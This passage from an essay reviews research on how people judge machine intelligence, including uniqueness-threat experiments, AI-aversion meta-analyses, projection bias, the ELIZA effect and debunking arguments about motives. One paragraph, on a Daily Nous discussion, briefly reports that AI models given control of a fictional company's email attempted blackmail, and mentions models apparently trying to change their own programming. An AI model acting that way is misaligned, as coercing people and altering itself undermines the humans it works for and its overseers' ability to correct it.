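In the second experiment, with 350 people, Xu and colleagues also measured "distinctiveness threat". Those who read about capable robots scored higher on it (d = 0.84), and the threat statistically accounted for part of the drop in how important they rated agency to being human. Ratings for feelings and desires didn't change. In the third experiment, with 330 people, one group read that robots' behaviour is enough to show humanlike agency, and the other read that it isn't, because the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. The first group again rated agency as less important to being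 human, but the effect was only about d = 0.23, calculated from the reported figures.

"Threat" is a strong word for what the experiments measured. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as that robots blur the boundaries between humans and machines. Someone pleased by this blurring would score as highly as someone distressed by it. The experiments therefore show that people who see more overlap between humans and robots give agency less weight as a mark of humanity, but not that they do so to feel better.

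Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no downgrading because they asked about abilities people have long credited to machines, such as computing and detecting sounds. That can't be the whole explanation, since communicating is on both lists. They also suggest that the importance people gave to feelings didn't rise in their own study because both groups had read about robots. If they are right, thinking about machines may be enough to produce Santoro and Monin's finding, however capable the machines are.

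The first column of figures is more relevant to the dispute than the second. People who read that robots have a lot of agency believed it, and rated robots' agency much higher than the group that read nothing did (d = 0.78). If they were defending human uniqueness, they did so by revising their idea of humans after crediting robots with agency.

Other experiments suggest that contact with AI can make people less attached to human uniqueness. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), people rated their own capacities to act and to feel higher after seeing a language model's responses than before, but considered these capacities less uniquely human. The higher self-ratings may be a kind of self-defence, but they don't protect the belief that humans are unique. Answering the same questions twice may also have affected the ratings.

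*AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people who dealt with humanlike machines came to see other people as less human, closer to how they saw the machines, and treated people worse. The effect was weaker when the machines had abilities incompatible with being human, or seemed to have high cognitive ability and nothing else. A simple theory in which people respond to AI by exalting humanity can't explain these results.

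### Liking a machine's work

Many people consider creativity one of the last things that only humans have, so art is a good place to look for human pride. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments, with 1,708 people, that varied whether an artwork was labeled as made by a person or by AI. People liked the same work less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as AI-made. Guanzhong Du, one of the researchers, says in UBC News' *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023) that people preferred whatever was labeled as human-made, regardless of who had actually made it.

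These experiments measure liking and one kind of competence, creativity, but not whether people think the machine is intelligent. They still come closer than most to testing whether people want to protect human uniqueness, because Millet and colleagues also measured how strongly each participant believed that creativity is uniquely human. The stronger the belief, the more the AI label lowered the ratings. Millet and colleagues conclude that people rate the work lower to defend a threatened worldview in which only humans create.

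The result has a simpler explanation. Anyone who believes that only humans are creative should expect a machine's painting to be less creative, and they can hold that belief, rightly or wrongly, without wanting it to be true. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure how much people want creativity to be uniquely human, as well as how firmly they believe it is. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) notes that the reason for the link with the belief remained unknown, and that all the participants came from two Western countries.

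A label also carries real information. People may reasonably think less of a sonnet when they learn that nobody struggled over it, and Aaronson doesn't want to frame pictures that he could replace by refreshing the page. That reasoning explains another finding less well. According to PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, Alwin de Rooij pooled nearly 200 effects from various studies and found that knowing an image comes from AI changes how people see even its colour and brightness. Learning who made a picture gives people no new information about how bright it is, so labels do bias them, though the bias could be a general distaste that affects how they see everything about the picture, with no thought of human uniqueness.

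People sometimes prefer AI to humans. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer an AI when they see it as more capable than humans and think the task doesn't need personal treatment. In the pooled data, people preferred the AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and the human otherwise (d = −0.50). MIT's Sloan business school says people tend to favour AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales and working out the period of a painting.

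The review found that people generally welcome machines that outperform humans when the task isn't personal. This fits poorly with the theory that people resist machines mainly to protect human superiority, since resistance should then be strongest where machines are superior. A patient who wants a human doctor may simply want someone who will listen to her.

The review can't show whether people underrate machines, however. It pooled data on people's preferences, in the form of attitudes or behaviour, and used coders' judgements of how capable AI seemed in each setting to explain them. If vanity makes people see machines as less capable, the review would miss that effect, because it doesn't examine what shapes perceptions of capability.

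### Rating a machine's competence

A second large review, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), is more relevant to this point. It analysed 440 effects from 76,142 people across two decades of consumer research. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI (d = −0.21). Responses became less negative over time, particularly judgements of performance or competence, where aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. Aversion was also smaller in studies that more closely resembled real life.

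Zehnle and colleagues found in their review that people denied machines competence less as the machines improved. If people did this to protect human uniqueness, we might expect the denial to grow instead, because there would be more to protect against. The review suggests that people in ordinary settings notice when machines get better. But it covers consumers judging particular products and came out before the results of 2026, so the pattern might not hold when people want to deny that machines have general intelligence.

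The two reviews differ on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a body, while the *Psychological Bulletin* review found that appreciation of AI, where it occurred, was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms. The reviews pooled different studies and sorted them differently, so neither average establishes how people respond to robots in general.

A smaller study, *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025), asked people to judge reasoning, which is closer to intelligence than what most consumer research measures. Participants rated the logic of two unlabelled texts on the same topic, one written by a person and one by AI. At least 90% could tell which text was the AI's.

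| Group | Participants | AI text | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught about logical reasoning first | 80 | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Not taught | 49 | 3.56 | 4.20 |

Both groups rated the human text higher on average, though the difference was clear only in the second group. The gap was larger there because that group scored the human text higher than the first group did, while giving the AI text about the same score. The human text may also have made the better argument, so ratings of this one pair of texts can't show that people were unfair.

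Participants who preferred the human text said the AI text lacked a reasoning process, while those who preferred the AI text praised its clear reasoning. Some of them also praised the studies it cited, which the AI had invented. Cun and colleagues conclude that earlier opinions about AI influence how people judge its logic. That is plausible, and favorable opinions evidently have an influence as well as unfavorable ones. But they didn't randomly assign the opinions or the labels, and participants gave their views of AI writing in the same session as their ratings, so reading a bad AI essay might reasonably have lowered someone's opinion of AI writing.

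*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a poster from a psychology conference in May 2026, is the most direct evidence that people deny machines competence to protect human identity. Its abstract reports ten studies of "zero-sum beliefs", here the belief that AI's gains are humanity's losses. Wang found that these beliefs cause aversion to AI by heightening the threat people feel to human identity. The threat then triggers two defensive responses, "competence denial" and "identification refusal". The effect is stronger when the AI is superior and when humans and AI share the task, and weaker when the task is dangerous.

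We would expect this pattern if people were guarding their status. Hardly anyone's pride depends on being the best at clearing mines, so people can leave that job to machines. The pattern also has a practical explanation, since people would rather lose a robot than a friend, whether or not they care about their status.

Wang seems to contradict the *Psychological Bulletin* review, which found that people tend to prefer an AI that seems more capable, but both could be right. Superiority might make an AI more attractive to most people and more threatening to those who see the relationship between humans and AI as zero-sum. A population average could hide that effect, so tests of Chen and colleagues' diagnosis should look at particular kinds of people.

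Wang's abstract is two sentences long, and no full paper seems to have appeared. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and doesn't explain how Wang measured denial. The measure matters because when people with zero-sum beliefs rate a machine lower than others do, they may be denying its competence, or the others may be overrating it. The lower rating is denial only if it is lower than the machine's performance warrants.

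### Crediting a machine with intelligence

Few experiments ask people directly how intelligent a machine is. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) did so in pilot studies for research on whether people assume that a more intelligent machine is also more moral. In the first pilot, 331 people in Britain read either that experts expected AI to surpass the most intelligent human or that experts thought it could never match us. In the second, 374 people read about an imaginary system called OmegaAI, whose work on a vaccine had either impressed independent experts or been judged by them to make almost no sense. Participants then rated how intelligent the machine was compared with a human, from −3 (much less) through 0 (equal) to 3 (much more).

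| What people read | Intelligence compared with a human | Morality compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pessimistic about AI | −0.78 | −1.65 |
| Experts optimistic about AI | 1.78 | −1.16 |
| Experts unimpressed by OmegaAI | −0.76 | −1.60 |
| Experts impressed by OmegaAI | 0.87 | −0.76 |

The articles had a very large effect on the ratings of intelligence (d = 1.79 in the first pilot and 1.06 in the second). Myers and Everett included these ratings only to check that participants had taken in what they read, not to test whether people deny machines intelligence, but the ratings still bear on that question. A report that machines will soon outdo the cleverest human is a very direct threat to human superiority, and people who read it also rated AI as more dangerous (d = 0.70). On average, they still rated AI as more intelligent than humans.

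People can easily agree with experts about a future or imaginary machine, and they may be more stubborn about one that has just taken over part of their job. An average can also hide a minority who refuse to change their minds. But if many people strongly needed to be the cleverest beings around, one paragraph of expert opinion shouldn't overcome that need so easily. Every group still rated the machine's morality below the human level, even where people thought the machine more intelligent. Members of the public can evidently judge intelligence and morality separately, much as the fourth camp does.

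### Assuming that what is hard for us is hard for machines

People can also underrate machines without wanting to. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people engage in "human projection", judging a machine as they would a person and so assuming that it finds the same things difficult. The assumption works well for people but can fail for ChatGPT, which passed a business degree exam but miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

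They put the idea in a formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. Suppose 80% of people fail a problem and the machine fails 20% of similar problems. Someone with λ = 0 correctly expects the machine to fail 20% of the time, someone with λ = 1 expects 80%, and someone with λ = 0.5 expects 50%.

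Projection also distorts what people learn from a result. A strong student rarely fails an easy problem, so failing one is a bad sign, but nearly everyone fails a very hard one. To use invented figures, suppose a strong student fails 2% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 20% of easy problems and 95% of hard ones. How hard a problem is for humans makes no difference to machines in this example, and a strong machine fails 18% of all problems while a weak one fails 50%. Before seeing any result, we think the machine is equally likely to be strong or weak.

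| Result we see | Chance that the machine is strong, if we judge it like a student | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 9% | 26% |
| Fails a hard problem | 39% | 26% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% | 62% |
| Solves a hard problem | 89% | 62% |

People who project human patterns of ability onto a machine become far too pessimistic about it after one silly mistake and far too optimistic after one brilliant success. They can make either error without having any feelings about human uniqueness.

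To find out whether people think like this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults recruited online and to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. People got 67% right on average, and ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT did about equally well on the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard.

Other participants then tried some of the problems and estimated the chance that the solver had answered each correctly, earning small sums of money for accurate estimates. The solver was a randomly chosen person for 222 of them and ChatGPT for 911. For each percentage point increase in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants' estimates fell by about 0.65 points for a person and about 0.32 points for ChatGPT. They expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, but it solved around 80% of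 both.

These participants didn't deny the machine credit overall. Their average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its actual performance and well above the 64% they gave a person. In 43% of their estimates, they were certain that ChatGPT would be right. Their mistakes were about where ChatGPT was strong, though people may be more willing to credit a computer with arithmetic than with poetry or friendship.

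Dreyfuss and Raux next showed each participant one result on another problem and asked for a new estimate. As they predicted, a success raised estimates of ChatGPT more if people found the problem hard, and a failure lowered them more if people found it easy. The effect for successes was about twice as strong. By their figures, a success on one of the hardest problems raised the estimate about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest, while a failure on one of the easiest lowered it only about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest. Projection can therefore help explain why people dismiss a machine after it fails at something easy, but in this experiment it did more to inflate their opinion after a success at something hard.

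The effect also persisted with practice. In another experiment, 117 people assigned 60 problems to a human or an AI and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. The best policy was to give the easy problems to the human, who was better at them, and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI was made to seem more human, with a name and a chatty style, 34% of participants ended up trusting it with everything, compared with 15% when it was a plain "black box".

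Dreyfuss and Raux found the opposite mistake in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that usually answers parents' questions well. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its real failures, which were equally useless but not equally understandable. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it doesn't help, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. Recommending baby food is just as unhelpful and much stranger. Parents who saw the stranger failures lost more trust in Dewey, and 39% of them chose a link to it afterwards, compared with 49% of the others. They were treating odd mistakes as a sign of general incompetence, as they might have if a person had made them.

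This resembles the reaction of people who see a model draw a good possum and then label its parts at random. Such a failure is real evidence against general intelligence, which has to cover easy tasks too, but it's a mistake to conclude that the model's successes at harder tasks must be fake. If a person failed in that way, it would usually be right to suspect cheating.

If people project human difficulty onto machines, their reaction to a machine should depend on which tasks it succeeds and fails at, and they should sometimes give it too much credit. If they are protecting human uniqueness, those who feel more threatened should give the same performance less credit. Dreyfuss and Raux found the first pattern but didn't ask how much participants cared about human uniqueness, so they can't rule out the second. The two tendencies may also work together. Santoro noticed that conversations about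 AlphaGo drifted towards what AI couldn't do, and people who look for a machine's silliest failures, for whatever reason, will find many that they can draw the wrong conclusion from.

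## The opposite error, and what a motive proves about a belief

People also give machines too much credit, as some of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did after seeing ChatGPT solve a problem that people find hard. The classic case is much older and involves a program with almost no abilities.

### ELIZA and its users

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a description of ELIZA, a program that exchanged typed messages with a person. It searched each message for a keyword, split the sentence at that point and fitted the pieces into a prepared reply. For example, it could find "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and reply "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The reply sounds sympathetic, but the program would have applied the same rule to a nonsensical statement that began with "I am".

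ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' words back to them. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, quotes Weizenbaum explaining that he chose this role because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a psychiatrist asks about the fishing fleet in San Francisco, the patient assumes he wants to hear the patient's answer, not that he is ignorant.

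Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. In a passage from his 1976 book, reproduced in the blog post *more from point of inflection* (2021), he also wrote that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. According to lecture notes in the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, he was also shocked that therapists suggested using such programs for therapy, and that some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language.

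He concluded that even a short encounter with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Deep Thought and delusions of grandeur*. He came to oppose programs that seem human and argued that people should keep some kinds of thinking for themselves. The tendency to see more understanding in a program than it has is now called the ELIZA effect.

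The secretary's request is weak evidence of a delusion. People also want privacy when they write a diary, without thinking the diary understands them. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam later called the story arrogant because it treated the woman's need to express her feelings as stupidity. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that many users avoided questions that would make ELIZA talk nonsense, which suggests they knew its limits and were playing along. The belief that ELIZA had solved language understanding is a much clearer mistake, and it concerned competence rather than feeling.

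Such mistakes don't require wishful thinking. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people watched triangles and a circle move and saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. They also cite the psychologist Justin Barrett's suggestion that evolution made us quick to see agents everywhere, because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does far less harm than missing a real one. If so, we are prone to see minds where there are none, whether or not we want company.

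Weizenbaum's remedy was to explain the program. He wrote that an observer who understands how such a program works moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Rodney Brooks complained about this habit, but Weizenbaum was right to encourage it for ELIZA, because the full explanation contains nothing that deals with meaning. Nobody can yet explain a language model that fully. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. We know that people overrated ELIZA because we know everything it did, so we can't use the comparison with ELIZA to determine whether people overrate Astra.

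The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only strengthen the ELIZA effect. That is a fair warning about conversation, where the observer supplies much of the meaning. It is less relevant to the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles or to a proof checked by computer, because the scoring doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the model.

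### What minds people see in today's machines

Most people don't credit modern AI systems with rich mental lives, which suggests that the ELIZA effect is weaker than Weizenbaum feared. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate a selection from 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. The others included a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity, then answered questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

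| What people rated | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and self-control | 22 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39 (Cicero, which plays the game Diplomacy) | 94 |
| Capacity for pain and pleasure | 5 (Roomba, a vacuum cleaner) | 17 (Jennie) | 97 |
| Moral responsibility for harm | 23 (Roomba) | 55 (Tesla's self-driving car) | 94 |
| Entitlement to moral concern | 18 (Roomba) | 36 (Jennie) | 95 |

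Participants thought ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated every AI below an ant for planning and self-control, even AlphaZero, although its description said it beats the best human chess players. That looks too low for planning, which is most of what a chess program does. But the score also covers self-control, and people may have been thinking of plans for one's own life, which an ant seems to have and a chess program doesn't. Participants were more generous about responsibility, and held the self-driving car about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

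Low averages can hide a minority with very different views. An average of 5 could mean that everyone answered 5, or that one person in ten answered 50 and the rest 0. Ladak and colleagues cite a representative American survey in which 10% of people said ChatGPT was sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, and 20% said that at least some existing AI was. So the ELIZA effect may be strong in some people even though most seem immune to it, at least when they answer a questionnaire. People who tell a researcher that a chatbot feels nothing may still act as if it has feelings, for example by apologising to it.

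People's answers also depend on how the machine is presented to them. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 people in November 2024 to watch one of three short videos or no video. The videos had mostly the same content, but one presented language models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

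| Kind of capacity | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning, remembering and having intelligence | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as holding beliefs, having intentions and being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point each. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, and it appeared again among 604 new participants nine months later. All the participants rated the same kind of system, so the difference came from the presentation, not from anything new the systems had done. A company that sells a chatbot as a friend can therefore expect people to find it more intelligent too.

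### Feeling, intelligence or both

Even people who watched the companion video credited language models with much less emotional capacity than cognitive capacity. But the emotional category includes some capacities that aren't really emotions, such as "having thoughts", while "having intelligence" is in the cognitive category. Many people seem willing to call a machine intelligent but reluctant to say that it thinks. This is either a contradiction or a distinction like the one Feser draws between having a skill and understanding.

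The two kinds of credit can still affect each other. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling the AI sentient made people think it was more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the reverse. It also raised ratings of the AI's overall mind, including both cognition and emotion, more than calling it autonomous did. If people infer thought from feeling more readily than the other way around, they may give a chatbot that expresses affection undeserved credit for competence.

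That credit doesn't necessarily lead to trust. In the first of Chen, Kim and colleagues' experiments, people who had watched the companion video trusted the output of language models less than those who had watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). We often feel this way about people too, such as a friend whose inner life we don't doubt but whose directions we don't trust.

It is easier to prove that people overestimate a machine's intelligence than that they overestimate its capacity to feel, because we can compare what they expect the machine to do with what it does. Dreyfuss and Raux did this with ChatGPT's answers to maths problems. Whether the 10% who consider ChatGPT sentient are mistaken depends on what consciousness requires, and we can't learn that by testing ChatGPT's maths.

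A discussion at Daily Nous shows how easily people slide from asking whether a system has agency to asking whether it has feelings. A reader named Andrew asked whether models that have apparently tried to blackmail users or change their own programming are showing agency. Another, writing as "Not so fast", answered that a chatbot which writes "I'm being enslaved! Free me!" has only produced text resembling other text. That is a good reply to anyone who infers suffering from the words, but a weaker one about agency, because whether a system takes steps towards a goal depends on what it does, whatever it feels. In experiments Anthropic reported in 2025, models given control of a fictional company's email did attempt blackmail.

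### Who gains from which belief

Since Weizenbaum's time, each side has accused the other of believing what suits it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, dismissed Weizenbaum's attitude as "more-human-than-thou".

People most often attribute the denial of machine intelligence to pride, or else to fear of losing work. That fear can lead someone either to deny what machines can do or to emphasize it. An illustrator may want to believe that machines can't draw, but if she is asking the government for protection, she has a reason to stress how well they draw. Critics who have predicted for years that neural networks would fail also have reputations to defend.

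Professional rivalry gives researchers on both sides a stake in whether AGI has been achieved. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term "AGI" appeared, calls it "a pejorative". She says it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on narrow problems, such as games. Someone who spent a career on narrow problems might resent hearing that the other group had succeeded, and someone in that group might announce success too soon.

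The people who claim success often have money at stake. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others introduced even the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to present a research programme and get money for it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI revived interest in AGI in the 2010s and later made the term central to their marketing. When Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, announced the Stargate data-centre project with Donald Trump, he promised Trump AGI within Trump's term. Asked about this in Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell said that the term has no very concrete meaning but gives people a story they can use to put their own interests first.

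In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht complains that the public has to sort through a mixture of marketing, science fiction and science. He is right that this is difficult, but not everyone who thinks machines are generally intelligent has an AI product to sell. Chen and colleagues, who argued for that view in *Nature*, are university researchers, and a philosopher who agrees with them on a blog presumably gains very little.

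### What a motive can and can't show

Freud blamed wounded pride for resistance to his own work, but he was more careful about motives when he wrote about religion. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), he defined an illusion as a belief driven largely by a wish, and said that illusions need not be false. His example was a girl who wants a prince to marry her and therefore believes that one will. Such marriages have occasionally happened.

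An argument that someone's motive undermines a belief, which philosophers call a debunking argument, has three steps:

1. He holds the belief because of a certain cause, such as pride.
2. That cause would have led him to hold it whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that he holds it gives us no reason to think it true.

The conclusion is about how well the belief is supported, not whether it is true. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis illustrated this in the 1940s with a man who believes he has a large balance at the bank. To find out whether he is right, we have to check his sums rather than study his wishes. If the sums are correct, his wishes don't matter.

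The second step is the hardest to establish, because people often have both a motive and good evidence for a belief. A father may badly want his daughter to have passed her driving test, but if he believes she passed because he has seen the certificate, his wish does not undermine the belief, since he would have believed otherwise if she had come home without one. The wish undermines his belief only to the extent that he would have held it whatever the evidence.

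Likelihood ratios make this more exact. Suppose we know nothing about a machine except what one expert thinks, and we start 50% confident that it has general intelligence. The table uses invented figures to compare three experts who might say that it doesn't.

| Expert | Chance of saying "no" if the machine lacks general intelligence | Chance of saying "no" if it has it | Likelihood ratio of a "no" | Our confidence that it lacks it, after a "no" |
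|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Leans towards "no" out of pride | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Would say "no" regardless | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

Pride makes an expert's "no" less informative, and in the extreme case worthless. But it never turns the "no" into evidence that the machine is intelligent, because a proud expert is still at least as likely to say "no" when the machine isn't intelligent as when it is. Someone who argues that machines must be intelligent because the doubters are so defensive makes this mistake.

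A proud expert's "yes" is stronger evidence of general intelligence than an impartial expert's. The proud expert says "yes" 40% of the time if the machine has general intelligence and 2% of the time if it doesn't, a ratio of 20. The impartial expert's figures are 80% and 10%, a ratio of 8. This is why Gary Marcus's praise for the Riemann proof is informative, and why an AI company's admission that its model falls short would be more informative than another announcement of success.

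Now suppose that a second person leans towards "yes" for money as strongly as the proud expert leans towards "no". If each says what suits him, their ratios multiply to 1, so we are back at 50% and have to look at the evidence ourselves. Either side could break the tie by showing that the other's motive distorts judgement more, but showing that the other has more at stake isn't enough. An investor with a billion dollars at risk may assess a machine carefully because a mistake would be expensive. The experiments on threatened uniqueness don't yet show how far pride lowers people's ratings of a machine below what its performance deserves, and an experiment on chief executives would be even harder to arrange.

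The calculation also applies only when an expert gives an opinion without an argument. If he gives an argument, we can examine it without knowing anything about him. For example, a mathematician's proof is still a proof if every step is valid, even if he was bribed.

### Doubters who say what would change their minds

A debunking argument works badly against a doubter who names his tests in advance. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus recalls that when he proposed his early tests for AGI, such as cooking in any kitchen, onlookers agreed that they were reasonable. If he would concede once a machine passed, his doubt depends on what machines do, and the second step of the argument fails. He might not keep his word, and he might have set the bar too high, which is one reason to ask the four questions about revised tests. But if the bar is too high, the right response is to argue for a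 lower one, and his motive for choosing it doesn't matter to that argument.

Marcus also accuses the companies of "mission creep", pointing out that in February 2023 OpenAI defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". A company that abandons a demanding definition of AGI when its product can't meet it is open to the same suspicion as a doubter who abandons a test when a machine passes it.

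A doubter who names no result that would change his mind is easier to suspect. Chen and colleagues describe "hypotheses that retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what machines have achieved. They consider this a dogma rather than a scientific theory. If one person keeps revising his prediction this way, we have some reason to think he would have doubted whatever happened.

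But he may still have an argument. Tim Maudlin, for example, gives the lookup table as his reason for never relying on output alone, and his pride has no bearing on whether that reason is good. The debunking argument is strongest against someone who names no test, gives no argument for not naming one, and has retreated before. Even then, it only entitles us to ignore his opinion, and whether the machine is intelligent remains an open question.

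### Why motives are still worth raising

A Daily Nous reader who signs as "Student Philosopher" thinks a compelling argument for machine intelligence would stand on its own, without insinuations about the people who reject it. Such an argument does stand on its own, but most of us can't check a proof in number theory or rerun a benchmark, so we have to decide whom to believe. A speaker's motives are relevant to that decision, which is why a juror may reasonably ask who is paying an expert witness.

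The best reason to raise motives is that they suggest where to look for unequal standards. If we suspect that pride makes a critic harder on machines, we can give him twenty essays with similar factual errors, label half of them at random as written by AI, and see whether he deducts more marks for the errors in those. The label may properly affect what he infers about the writer's understanding, but it shouldn't change how many marks he deducts for an error. If we suspect that a company's finances have influenced its claims, we can ask which tests it left out and have someone independent run them.

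Either check could reveal an unequal standard, and that result would be valid even if we had guessed the motive wrongly. The critic might mark machines harshly out of habit, and the company might have left out a test because it was short of time. If the critic deducts the same marks whichever label he sees, we should stop claiming that pride has affected his marking, however proud he is.
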